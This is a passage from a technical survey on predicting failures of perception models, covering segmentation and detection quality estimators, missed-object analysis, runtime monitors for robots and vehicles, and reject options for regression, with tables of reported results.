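Rottmann and Schubert (2019), in *Uncertainty Measures and Prediction Quality Rating for the Semantic Segmentation*, extended MetaSeg to several resolutions, mainly to help with distant objects. They cut 15 nested crops from the middle of each photograph, enlarged them to full size and ran the network on the original and the crops. They added the mean and variance of the uncertainty across these 16 versions as features, along with some others. They also replaced the regressions with small neural networks. The next table compares the steps on one set of MobilenetV2 segments.

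| Features and model | Accuracy | AUROC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy, regression | 70.2% | 0.777 | 0.544 |
| Original MetaSeg features, regression | 77.2% | 0.852 | 0.791 |
| All features, regression | 79.6% | 0.874 | 0.817 |
| All features, neural network | 81.9% | 0.899 | 0.848 |

The new features and the neural networks each account for about half of the improvement over the original. Merging the crops also raised the segmentation's mean IoU from 61.9% to 62.9%.

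The ratio of a segment's area to its boundary, used alone, was accurate 77.3% of the time, as often as all the original features together. Many false segments are probably small fragments, which are easy to recognise by shape. But a distant pedestrian is also a small segment, so a designer who deletes flagged segments should check how many of them show real people.

Video offers more evidence, because false segments tend to flicker. Rottmann and colleagues describe a version that follows each segment through up to ten earlier frames. With stronger prediction models, it raised the AUROC for finding false segments by 5 percentage points over single-frame regression, to 0.887. They also trained it without human labels by treating a stronger network's segmentation as the truth. This predicted IoU almost as well as training on human labels (R² 0.869 against 0.870) but was worse at finding false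 segments (AUROC 0.864 against 0.887).

### Point clouds and boxes

Many vehicles also carry lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. *False Positive Detection and Prediction Quality Estimation for LiDAR Point Cloud Segmentation* (Colling, Rottmann and colleagues, 2021) adapted MetaSeg to this data. The resulting method, LidarMetaSeg, projects the points onto a flat image, fills the gaps from neighbouring points and computes features like MetaSeg's for each segment. It also uses the distance of the points and the strength of their reflections, makes its predictions with decision trees, and maps the results back to the points.

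| Data and network | Accuracy: accept all | Accuracy: entropy | Accuracy: LidarMetaSeg | AUROC: entropy | AUROC: LidarMetaSeg | R²: entropy | R²: LidarMetaSeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticKITTI, SalsaNext | 79.4% | 80.1% | 86.3% | 0.808 | 0.912 | 0.482 | 0.661 |
| SemanticKITTI, Cylinder3D | 84.5% | 85.2% | 88.4% | 0.838 | 0.908 | 0.503 | 0.616 |
| nuScenes, Cylinder3D | 89.9% | 89.9% | 91.0% | 0.828 | 0.901 | 0.393 | 0.488 |

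On nuScenes, LidarMetaSeg separates false segments from correct ones much better than entropy does, as measured by AUROC. Its accuracy is only slightly higher than that of accepting every segment, which is already right 90% of the time. Adding uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout made no significant difference.

An object detector gives a failure predictor less information because it doesn't return class probabilities for every pixel, but it does produce many candidate boxes. The detector discards boxes with scores below a threshold, then applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box and removes other boxes of the same class that overlap it strongly. It repeats the suppression step on the remaining candidates until none are left.

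A box is more likely to contain an object if many suppressed candidates cluster around it. *MetaDetect* (Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann, 2020) therefore counts these candidates and measures how much their scores, sizes and positions vary. It combines these measurements with the box's own score, class probabilities and shape to predict the box's IoU and whether it is at least 0.5. The table compares MetaDetect with a model that uses only the score, for boxes with a score of at least 0.5.

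| Detector and data | Accuracy: score | Accuracy: MetaDetect | AUROC: score | AUROC: MetaDetect | R²: score | R²: MetaDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 85.3% | 90.4% | 0.918 | 0.964 | 0.397 | 0.449 |
| YOLOv3, Pascal VOC | 81.1% | 85.3% | 0.877 | 0.931 | 0.347 | 0.385 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 73.8% | 80.9% | 0.806 | 0.898 | 0.232 | 0.279 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 78.1% | 78.7% | 0.848 | 0.861 | 0.418 | 0.433 |

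Schubert and colleagues balanced the numbers of right and wrong boxes, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The gains were large for YOLOv3 but small for Faster R-CNN on COCO.

MetaDetect's highest AUROC was 0.9993, for Faster R-CNN on KITTI with a score threshold of 10⁻¹². At that threshold the score alone reached 0.9982, probably because most of the extra boxes were obviously false. At a threshold of 0.1, MetaDetect reached 0.969 and the score alone 0.958. AUROC values for detectors are therefore hard to compare unless the thresholds match.

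Some boxes that MetaDetect rated as very likely correct had an IoU of zero because the annotators had missed a real object, so MetaDetect may also help find labelling errors.

### Missed objects

A rule can reject a false box based on its score, but a missed object may leave no output to score. Suppose a scene contains 100 objects, and a detector finds 80 of them, misses 20 and draws 10 false boxes. A reject option that removes 8 of the false boxes catches 80% of the errors among the boxes. If the missed objects also count as errors, it catches 8 out of 30, or 27%.

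In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) traced each object a detector missed to the stage where it was lost: proposing candidate boxes, adjusting their position, classifying them or suppressing duplicates. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of objects and RetinaNet 32.7%. The table divides these misses by cause.

| What went wrong | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
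|---|---|---|
| No candidate box matched the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| The adjustment moved a good box off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| The classifier treated the object as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| The classifier chose another class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| A badly placed box with a higher score suppressed a good one | 7.1% | 6.6% |

Most misses come from the classifier, so lowering the score threshold can recover some of them, though it also adds false boxes. It can't recover objects that no candidate matched, which for Faster R-CNN were a fifth of the misses, or about 6% of all objects.

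Some misses are visible in the output. Miller and colleagues also sorted the misses with TIDE, an older scheme that uses only the final boxes. About half had a nearby box with the wrong class or a poor position, and the rest had no such box. A predictor such as MetaDetect could flag the nearby box, which would at least show that something was wrong there.

The causes of missed objects varied with the conditions. In images a humanoid robot took from unusual angles, the detectors missed 37.5% and 48.5% of objects, mostly by confusing one class with another. In images from robots exploring underground, they missed about 17%, and mistaking objects for background caused 83% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 95% of RetinaNet's. A fix that works on benchmark photographs may therefore do little for a particular robot.

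Miller and colleagues suggest a warning when Faster R-CNN's first stage proposes a likely object but the final output has no box there. Whenever the classifier treated an object as background, the first stage had proposed a matching region for it. But the first stage proposes 1,000 regions per image, most of which contain no object, so the warning would need a good way to filter them.

### Extra candidates and a filter

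One remedy is to generate more candidates than the network would normally return, then remove the false ones with a predictor like MetaSeg. (Another is to raise an alarm for the whole camera frame.)

The extra candidates can come from a different decision rule. A segmentation network normally gives each pixel its most probable class, which works against rare classes. Rottmann and colleagues describe dividing each class's probability by how often that class appears at that position in the training images. Suppose a pixel has a probability of 0.90 for road and 0.05 for person, and road appears there in 60% of training images and person in 1%. Dividing gives 1.5 for road and 5 for person, so the pixel is labeled as person. On Cityscapes, the network missed fewer people with this rule but produced more false or oversized segments.

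Video can also supply candidates. *False Negative Reduction in Video Instance Segmentation using Uncertainty Estimates* (Maag, 2021) tracked objects from frame to frame. If an object vanished, the method estimated where it should be and copied its last outline there, for at most ten frames, or one second. On KITTI street scenes, this added 11,787 outlines to the 19,239 that the network Mask R-CNN had produced with no score threshold. About two-thirds of the combined set were wrong, so the method needed a filter.

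Maag compared the filtered set with the network's own outlines at a range of score thresholds, measuring the area under the curve of precision (the share of accepted outlines that are right) against recall (the share of real objects found). The area rose from 91.2% to 92.4% for Mask R-CNN and from 78.6% to 81.4% for YOLACT, a lighter network. Some of the gain may come from the filter, since Maag didn't apply the same one to the network's own outlines. The method can't help with objects the network never found, and Maag left these out of the evaluation, along with frames before an object's first detection. This excluded up to 2% of the true outlines for Mask R-CNN and up to 18% for YOLACT.

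Maag and Rottmann (2022), in *False Negative Reduction in Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift using Depth Estimation*, found candidates for missed road users in single photographs. One network estimates the distance of every pixel, and a second uses only this depth map to separate road users from background. Where the second network predicts a road user and the ordinary segmentation predicts background, the pixel gets the most probable road-user class. A filter then removes segments that are probably false. Here the ordinary segmentation also had a filter, so the comparison better isolates the effect of the extra candidates. The table gives recall at 80% precision for the stronger of two segmentation networks. All the networks and filters that separated road users from background were trained on Cityscapes.

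| Test photographs | Segmentation alone | With candidates from depth |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 94.5% | 97.2% |
| A2D2, with country roads and highways | 70.8% | 77.2% |
| Indian roads | 88.5% | 93.3% |
| Small obstacles on the road | 39.4% | 45.1% |

The added outlines were less exact, and mean IoU on Cityscapes fell 4.7 percentage points from 90.3%. For a car, finding one more cyclist may well be worth some less exact outlines. But the filter can fail when conditions change. With the weaker segmentation network on A2D2, adding candidates cut recall at 80% precision from 58.7% to 26.9%. After Maag and Rottmann retrained the filter on about 100 labelled A2D2 images, recall reached 80.6%.

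### Judging a whole medical scan

Medical tasks such as measuring a tumour or planning radiotherapy often use a segmentation as a whole. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) therefore asked, in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, whether a system should accept or reject each complete scan. They measured error as 1 minus the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The boxes in the first IoU example have a Dice score of 2 × 50 / 200, or 0.5.

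The obvious confidence score is the average uncertainty over all pixels, but pixels at the edge of an organ are often uncertain even when the segmentation is good. A large organ has more edge, so its scan can get a low confidence score just because of the organ's size. Ignoring the edges or using only the least confident patch of the image helped a little on some data sets. *ValUES* (Kahl, Lueth and Jaeger, 2024) provides a framework for testing such components separately, with failure detection as one of five applications. Zenk and colleagues note that in both studies the best way to combine pixel scores varied by data set.

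Pairwise Dice measures confidence by how closely five separately trained networks agree on the same scan. It averages the Dice scores of the ten pairs of segmentations and doesn't use pixel uncertainty. Zenk and colleagues tested it on a simplified set of two-dimensional brain images and five collections of three-dimensional scans. It had the best AURC overall and was often close to a perfect ranking. On the kidney and Covid scans, pairwise Dice lowered AURC by more than 0.1 compared with one network's average uncertainty. The accepted segmentations therefore had a Dice score more than 0.1 higher, averaged over all levels of coverage, though part of this gain came from the five networks segmenting better together. Comparing repeated runs of one network with dropout came a close second and needs only one trained network.

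A network trained to predict the Dice score directly often came third, but it did much worse on the Covid scans and on the prostate collection, which had only 26 training cases. Mahalanobis distance was the best method on most data sets at recognising scans from unfamiliar sources, but it was not among the best at finding bad segmentations.

Pairwise Dice can't detect an error that all five networks share. In one kidney scan, they agreed on marking tissue outside the kidneys, so confidence was high and the error went unflagged.

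### Coverage by pixel, object and image

The same reject option can have very different coverage depending on what counts as an output. Suppose each of 100 photographs has 20 segments and a million pixels, and the reject option rejects 100 of the 2,000 segments. If each rejected segment has 2,000 pixels, coverage is 95% by segment and 99.8% by pixel.

Suppose a system rejects 100 of the 2,000 segments in 100 photographs, each with 20 segments, and rejects every photograph that contains a rejected segment. Coverage by image, the share of photographs it accepts, then depends on where the rejected segments are. It is 95% if they fill five photographs and zero if every photograph contains one. If each segment instead has an independent 5% chance of rejection, coverage by image averages about 36%, because 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36.

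Colling and colleagues left out lidar segments with fewer than ten points, which removed about 87% of the segments in SemanticKITTI but only 1% of the points. They found similar results with other minimum sizes. However, a distant pedestrian may reflect only a few points, so leaving out that segment would barely change a figure based on points.

None of these coverage figures accounts for missed objects. When a segmentation model labels a pedestrian as road, the pedestrian's pixels count as accepted road pixels, and when a detector draws no box, there is nothing to reject. An operator therefore also needs to know the share of real objects that the system finds after rejection, because the rejection rule may remove correct boxes too.

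The choice of unit also affects statistical guarantees. The binomial bound in the previous section needs 59 independent accepted outputs without an error to certify an error rate below 5%. Fifty-nine segments from one photograph share the same camera, light and scene, so they are much weaker evidence than segments from 59 unrelated photographs. Consecutive video frames have the same problem. A designer can avoid it by treating each photograph, or all the frames from one drive, as one example and measuring a loss for each, such as the share of objects the system missed, but will then need many more labelled images.

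## Monitoring networks for robots and vehicles

An alarm for the whole camera frame can warn of objects that the detector drew no box around. Roboticists use the term introspection for predicting that perception is failing or soon will. The prediction is based on sensor data or on a network's internal activations, which are the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output. It usually comes from a separate network, the monitor, which runs alongside the perception system without changing its outputs. A robot can respond to an alarm with the usual fallbacks or by looking at the scene from another position.

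Monitors differ in what they read, and this limits the failures they can reveal.

| The monitor reads | It can reveal | It can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Glare, blur, darkness or strange scenery, before the perception system has even run | Errors on images that look easy |
| Activations | Signs of trouble in the features, even where the detector draws no box | Errors where the features look normal |
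| Outputs over time | Low scores, odd shapes, and boxes that flicker or vanish | Objects that never produced an output |

A monitor that reads activations also needs access to the network's internals, and developers may have to retrain the monitor when the network changes.

### A drone in a forest

In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) built a monitor for a small drone that flew between trees using a single forward-facing camera. The perception system estimated distances from successive images. A planner then compared 78 possible paths, each 5 metres long, and chose one that seemed free of obstacles.

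They needed images on which perception had failed to train the monitor, but marking every tree by hand in hours of video was impractical. They mounted a stereo pair of cameras next to the single camera during data-collection flights and treated the stereo distances as ground truth. Each image's label was the share of paths that the perception system had correctly judged safe or unsafe. For example, if it judged 66 of the 78 paths correctly, the label would be 85%. They collected 60,000 images in summer and winter and trained on 50,000 of them.

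The monitor has two halves, one that processes the current image and one that processes optical flow, the apparent motion of each pixel over several frames. A support vector machine turns their combined features into a failure score between 0 and 1. When the score passed 0.5, the drone stopped following its plan and moved sideways, up or down for three seconds without turning, because fast rotation and bad exposure were known to cause perception errors.

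With the monitor, the drone averaged about 1,000 metres at 1.5 metres per second before the pilot had to prevent a crash. It flew clearly farther than without the monitor, and the difference was larger where the trees were dense. The monitor raised alarms on overexposed images, during sharp rotations and over open ground. Nobody recorded true distances on these test flights, so the results show that the alarm and the manoeuvre together helped, but not what share of the alarms were correct.

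Daftry and colleagues also claimed that raw input is a better basis for predicting failure than the model's own uncertainty. They discarded the images rated least reliable and measured the depth error on the rest. The error was lower when they rated images with the monitor than with the average variance of the system's depth estimates. This held for three ways of estimating depth, and for the least accurate of them the variance was hardly better than chance. But the monitor, unlike the variance, was trained on 50,000 images with known errors, so its advantage may be due more to that training than to its use of raw input.

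*Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) reports a fairer test. It compares two ways to detect the failures of a network that estimates depth from stereo images of a simulated city. A pixel counted as a failure if its estimated depth was wrong by more than a metre. The first method was a monitor that takes the image as input. The second measured how much three separately trained copies of the depth network disagreed, and was tested with and without tuning on labelled data.

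| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Three networks, tuned | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Three networks, untuned | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The figures seem to be averages over failed and correct pixels, because another method that flagged almost nothing still had a recall of 0.5. Once tuned, the model's own disagreement was about as good as the monitor, and it had the better F1 (0.72 against 0.65) in a neighbourhood that neither the model nor the monitor had trained on. The monitor's probabilities fitted the actual errors slightly better. The monitor's big advantage was speed, at 17 milliseconds per image against 245 for the three networks.

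### Robots that label their own errors

The drone's stereo cameras are one example of how robots collect the same information more than once. Rabiee and Biswas use disagreements between these measurements as labels. They compare ordinary cameras with a depth camera or lidar, which may be fitted to only a few robots in a fleet, to find where the ordinary cameras got the distance wrong. They also compare images taken at different times. If a robot rolls a metre forward, geometry determines how far a mark on the wall should move in the image, and any difference from that distance is an error. Both checks let the robot gather training data wherever it works, without human annotators.

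They applied the check over time to visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which works out a robot's position by following landmarks from image to image. They used only labels for which the robot's estimated movement agreed with lidar. The monitor learned to identify landmarks as unreliable on the robot's own moving shadow, on reflections, in glare and on pedestrians. The system then gave these landmarks less weight, which is a partial form of rejection.

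With the monitor, the average distance between tracking failures, in which the robot loses its position, rose from 357 to 621 metres on a college campus and from 313 to 450 metres in simulation. It had almost no room to improve results on KITTI's street scenes, because the original system never lost track there. False rejections can also cause failures. Two of the simulated drives had more failures with the monitor, because few landmarks stay in view during fast turns and too few were left after the system discounted the doubtful ones.

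A robot that loses track may still complete its journey. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2022) addresses navigation failures such as collisions and getting stuck. Its monitor picks out image patches where the estimated depth is probably wrong. Other networks use those patches to predict whether the robot will fail, and the planner avoids routes where it probably would. Training these networks did require people to mark the failures in the logs. The table compares this planner with one that avoids only places where the robot has already failed.

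| Setting | Tasks | Completed, with monitor | Completed, past failures only | Failures avoided, with monitor | Failures avoided, past failures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, maze | 11 | 100% | 73% | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Real robot, floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Simulation | 100 | 97% | 83% | 75 of 78 | 61 of 78 |

The real-robot numbers are small, but the results are consistent across all three settings. Rabiee and colleagues also trained one network to predict navigation failures directly from images. It did as well in familiar surroundings but much worse in new ones, probably because navigation failures are too rare to learn from, while depth errors are plentiful.

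### From average precision to a single missed object

A monitor for an object detector needs a definition of a failed frame, and researchers have changed the one they use. *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) used mean average precision (mAP), the area under the precision-recall curve averaged over the object classes. A frame failed if its mAP was below a threshold, which they set so that a chosen percentage of frames would fail.

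Their monitor reads the last layer of the detector's feature extractor. When training and test images came from the same collection, its AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 on KITTI and 0.80 to 0.82 on BDD, a larger and more varied set of driving images. When the detector and monitor were trained on one collection and tested on the other, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.86. The monitor caught a larger share of failed frames in these unfamiliar settings, 79–82% compared with 52–66%. But in the setting with the lowest AUROC, where it caught 81% of them, it must also have flagged at least 28% of the good frames, or at least 64% if the ROC curve had its usual bowed shape.

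In the same experiments, Rahman and colleagues expected crowded frames to be hard, so they tried the number of confident boxes as a warning sign, but later discarded it. On KITTI its AUROC was 0.13 for one detector and 0.11 for the other, far worse than guessing. Reversed, so that few boxes signal trouble, the count scores 0.87 and 0.89, and the 0.89 beats every trained monitor they tried on that detector. This is probably because missing the only car in a frame reduces the average precision for cars to zero, while missing one of ten lowers it by about a tenth. The label therefore picks out nearly empty frames and can hide a missed pedestrian in a crowd. On BDD the reversed count reached only 0.64, so the monitors there had learned more than the number of boxes.

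Frame-by-frame mAP also jumps after negligible changes of viewpoint, which would cause needless alarms. *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) therefore predicted mAP over ten frames at a time. A monitor that used all the detector's layers had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for one that used only the detector's boxes and scores. The size of that gap is uncertain because the output-based results for two detectors are the same four numbers in a different order, which looks like a copying error. The monitor added 3.3 milliseconds to the detector's running time of 28 milliseconds.

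More recent work counts a frame as an error if the detector misses at least one labelled object. Keser and Knoll (2026) explain that averaging over classes can mask individual misses. Their monitor, LFA (layer feature attention), averages the activations of four layers over the image and learns how much weight to give each layer. They tested it on KITTI and BDD100K with two detectors, Faster R-CNN and DETR, and compared it with monitors that read only the detector's confidence scores or only its last feature layer. The last two columns give the share of error frames that each monitor failed to flag at its operating threshold.

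| Data and detector | AUROC: scores | AUROC: last layer | AUROC: LFA | Missed: last layer | Missed: LFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 | 6.0% | 21.0% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 33.3% | 13.2% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 | 4.2% | 3.1% |

LFA had the best AUROC each time, though on BDD100K the plain confidence scores were nearly as good. On KITTI with Faster R-CNN, about half of its gain over using only the last layer came from using several layers, since a plain average of them reached 0.820. The miss rates are harder to compare because each monitor flags a different share of the good frames. All the monitors ran in under a millisecond.

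LFA assesses each frame separately. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, asked whether a short history helps, as it might when a van gradually hides a cyclist. They monitored CenterPoint, which detects objects in lidar data, on nuScenes street scenes with two labelled frames per second. They counted a frame as an error if CenterPoint missed any road user in a corridor extending 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. TRIM summarises each activation channel with five statistics, such as its mean and maximum, and passes the summaries from four successive frames to a small network.

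| Monitor | AUROC | Error frames caught at threshold 0.5 | Good frames flagged at threshold 0.5 | Good frames flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence score | 0.436 | – | – | 95.7% |
| Same features, one frame | 0.686 | 73.5% | 47.3% | 81.8% |
| TRIM, four frames | 0.704 | 66.1% | 37.0% | 75.9% |

History helped only a little. At a threshold of 0.5, TRIM missed about 34% of the error frames, and this rate varied by about 10 percentage points between training runs. The final network adds 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and computing the statistics takes less than a millisecond on a graphics card.

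Yatbaz and colleagues also trained a version with an extra layer to predict errors in later frames. Its AUROC was 0.692 for the current frame, 0.697 for half a second ahead, 0.687 for 1.5 seconds and 0.668 for 2.5 seconds. A detector that misses an object now will often still miss it half a second later, so a monitor can do well on the later frame just by recognising the present error. The scores for later frames are therefore weaker evidence of early warning than they seem. A test of early warning would have to count only misses that begin after the prediction is made.

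### How many frames the alarm would reject

In the TRIM test set, 15% of frames were errors. That is enough to work out what a vehicle would experience at different settings.

| Error frames caught | Good frames flagged | All frames flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 28% | 27% |
| 66% (threshold 0.5) | 37% | 41% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% | 55% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 68% | 20% |
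| 95% | 76% | 79% | 18% |

At a threshold of 0.5, a quarter of the monitor's alarms are correct, compared with 15% for random alarms. It flags a frame every 1.2 seconds on average. A car could not brake or call for a driver that often, so Yatbaz and colleagues propose TRIM as one signal among several.

Error frames seem to be common in Keser and Knoll's KITTI results, although they attribute LFA's 21% miss rate to DETR making so few errors that error frames are rare. The last-layer monitor caught 94% of error frames with an F1 of 0.952, so 96% of its alarms were right (if F1 refers to error frames, as the miss rate does). Given its AUROC of 0.891, it must also have flagged at least 5% of the good frames. False alarms could then be as few as 4% of all alarms only if error frames made up about 60% or more of all frames. In that case, LFA would flag at least 48% of all frames. By the same reasoning,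 it would flag more than half with Faster R-CNN on BDD100K.

Such numbers are unsurprising given the label. Suppose a detector has a 90% chance of finding each object, independently of the others. With two objects in view, 19% of frames contain a miss, and with twenty, 88% do. A monitor can therefore get a respectable AUROC by learning to recognise busy streets. The confidence score's AUROC of 0.436 in the TRIM test may reflect this. Yatbaz and colleagues suspect that error frames contain more objects, so the highest score among them tends to be higher too. Any monitor trained on this label should at least outperform a count of the detected objects.

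### Which misses matter

The label also treats a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane like a pedestrian just ahead. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure a miss by how hard the vehicle would have to brake to avoid a collision. If both keep a constant speed until the braking starts, the required deceleration is

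a = v² / (2(R − vt))

where v is the closing speed, R the distance and t the reaction time. At 10 metres per second with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a stationary object 50 metres ahead requires 1.1 m/s², which is gentle braking. At 10 metres it requires 7.1 m/s², close to an emergency stop.

In one recording, a car's detector missed another car in the same lane for about 16 seconds. The required braking peaked at 2.4 m/s² and fell to zero as both cars came to a halt, but frame-level labels would mark some 160 frames as equally bad. Over two data sets, 65% to 93% of the detectors' errors, including phantom objects, were below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error. The calculation needs the true positions of objects, so it can't run in a car, but it could supply better labels for training and testing a monitor.

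A simpler remedy is to ignore everything outside a danger zone. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that compares the objects found by different perception models. Comparing all of them would cause frequent alerts about harmless mismatches, so the monitor checks only a zone that expands around the vehicle according to its speed, direction and steering angle. TRIM's corridor serves the same purpose, but its labels still marked 15% of frames as errors.

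In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) count an image as unsafe only if the detector misses a person. Their monitor compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and raises an alarm when the two don't match. On COCO, the detector found 64.3% of people overall and 84.5% of those in images the monitor accepted, with the threshold set to reject 5% of safe images. With older methods for detecting unfamiliar images, the second figure was about 65%. Most of the monitor's advantage disappeared on drawings, paintings, bad weather and other unusual images, where it averaged 34.2% and the best of the older methods 32.8%. Recall among accepted images also has the same weakness as selective risk. It leaves out the people in rejected images, so it can rise because the monitor rejects crowded images.

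A monitor can also be trained on labels that mark the harm itself, such as a collision. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) trained a monitor in a simulator to predict collisions of a complete driving system, Baidu's Apollo. With 5% of safe frames flagged, it caught up to 37.8 percentage points more of the dangerous frames than earlier monitors. The median warning came 2.8 to 4.2 seconds ahead, which is long enough to brake. The monitor raises no alarm when the system misses a parked car that poses no collision risk. It is still unknown whether the warnings would be as good on real roads.

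Researchers have also applied failure prediction to robots controlled directly by a learned policy, a network that turns camera images into actions, but the evidence is still thin. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only if the observations and the planned actions both look abnormal. It sets its thresholds on successful runs alone, which can limit false alarms but doesn't show how many failures it will miss. *FailureSpot* (2026) also sets its threshold on successful runs, but it compares the time of each alarm with the moment the failure began. TRIM's labels don't allow this test of early warning. Knowing the kind of failure would help a robot choose a fallback, and *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tried to predict it. The monitor's top prediction was right 54% to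 57% of the time on real-robot tasks it had trained on, and 13% to 22% of the time on new tasks, where guessing would have achieved 20%.

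## Rejecting predictions of continuous quantities

A predicted distance, drug dose or electrical load is almost always off by some amount, so designers of regression models, which predict numbers, have to decide what counts as a failure. One way is to set a tolerance. Rabiee and Biswas, for example, counted a depth estimate as a failure if it was wrong by more than a metre. Every output is then either right or wrong, as in classification, and measures such as detection probability work the same way. The other way is to keep the size of each error, usually squared. Selective risk then becomes the mean squared error of the accepted predictions.

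The two definitions can rank inputs differently. Suppose a model's prediction for input A is always 3 metres off, while its prediction for input B is exact 99% of the time and 40 metres off the other 1%. The average squared errors are 9 for A and 16 for B, so a rule based on squared error rejects B before A. With a tolerance of 2 metres, the prediction for A always fails and the prediction for B fails 1% of the time, so a rule based on the tolerance rejects A before B.

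El-Yaniv and Wiener's *Pointwise Tracking the Optimal Regression Function* uses rejection to keep accepted predictions within a chosen distance of those made by the best model of the same type. This gives little protection if even the best model is inaccurate. For example, if the models are straight lines and the true relation is curved, a prediction can be close to the best line but far from the truth.

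### The variance rule

Let m be the average true value for inputs like the one at hand, σ² the variance of the true values around m, and f the model's prediction. The error Y − f is the sum of Y − m, which averages zero, and the fixed amount m − f. Squaring and averaging gives

expected squared error = σ² + (m − f)²

The second term is the squared bias. It disappears if the model predicts m, and the expected loss from accepting is then σ². If a rejection costs λ, the system should accept when

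σ² ≤ λ

Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020) prove in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN* that predicting m and applying this threshold is the best possible strategy under squared error. This is the regression counterpart of Chow's rule for classification. The cost λ is in squared units, so setting it to 4 square metres means accepting predictions where the true distance has a standard deviation of up to 2 metres. Because λ is hard to interpret, they prefer to fix the share of inputs to reject, which requires only unlabelled data once the variance has been modelled.

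### When the prediction is biased

Real models don't predict m exactly. In this invented example, a car estimates the distance to two vehicles.

| | Vehicle in fog | Unusual lorry in clear weather |
|---|---|---|
| Average true distance | 40 m | 40 m |
| Prediction | 40 m | 43 m |
| Variance | 4 m² | 1 m² |
| Squared bias | 0 m² | 9 m² |
| Expected squared error | 4 m² | 10 m² |
| Chance of an error above 2.5 m, if the noise is normally distributed | 21% | 69% |

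With λ = 3, the variance rule rejects the first prediction and accepts the second, which is much worse. Denis and colleagues' formula for the loss above the optimum has a separate term for the squared bias on accepted inputs, so knowing the variance exactly wouldn't remove that term. Their proof that the method approaches the optimum assumes that the bias vanishes as the training data grow.

For a biased model, the system should instead accept a prediction when its whole expected squared error, including the squared bias, is at most λ. An estimate of an error's size can show that a prediction is bad without showing whether it is too high or too low, so the designer may not be able to correct the bias by subtracting it.

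### Estimating the size of an error

A classifier's softmax output can serve as a confidence score, but a regression model that predicts only an average has no equivalent, as Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, point out. One remedy is to give the network a second output, s², and train both outputs with the loss

½ ln s² + (y − f)² / (2s²)

For a group of similar inputs, this loss is smallest when s² equals the network's average squared error on them, so in principle s² includes the squared bias. But the network learns s² from its errors on the training data, which are usually smaller than its errors on new inputs.

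An ensemble adds the average of its networks' s² values to the variance of their predictions. If all the networks wrongly put the lorry at 43 metres, that variance is zero and doesn't reveal the error. *Position* (2025) reports an experiment with this problem. Regularization, which keeps a network's function simple, had caused a systematic error, and the ensemble overestimated the noise and underestimated the uncertainty about the model.

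A designer can also train a second model to predict the first model's squared residuals, which are the squared differences between its predictions and the true values. Squared residuals on held-out data include the bias, so a second model trained on them could learn that predictions for such lorries are poor. *Model Agnostic Explainable Selective Regression via Uncertainty Estimation* (Pugnana, Mougan and Nielsen, 2023) compared several methods on 69 data sets. With a target coverage of 50%, a second model fitted to training residuals reduced mean squared error by about 11% on average. A method that refits the original model on many random resamples of its training data, and uses the variance of the resulting error estimates, reduced it by about 46%.

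Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which counted any experiment that missed its coverage target as no improvement. The model fitted to training residuals met its target in only about 41% of experiments because it had overfitted. A version fitted to residuals from held-out parts of the training data met it in roughly 90%, but resampling still reduced the error significantly more at 75% coverage.

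Another possible score is the width of a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. For a 95% interval, the simplest conformal method finds an error size that about 95% of calibration examples stay below, then extends the interval by that amount on either side of each prediction. All the intervals then have the same width, so ranking inputs requires a version that adapts the width to each input. *From Conformal Predictions to Confidence Regions* (2024) found that estimated variance was often too low, while interval width was often above the true standard deviation, so rejecting wide intervals is the more cautious rule. However, the 95% probability applies to all inputs together and may not hold for the accepted ones.

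Any of these estimates can be wrong where training data are scarce. Noskov, Fishkov and Panov (2023), in *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing*, therefore accept a prediction only if a statistical test shows that the variance is below λ. In the simplest version, which estimates the variance from the k training examples near the input, the condition at 95% confidence is approximately

estimated variance ≤ λ × (1 − 1.645 √(2/k))

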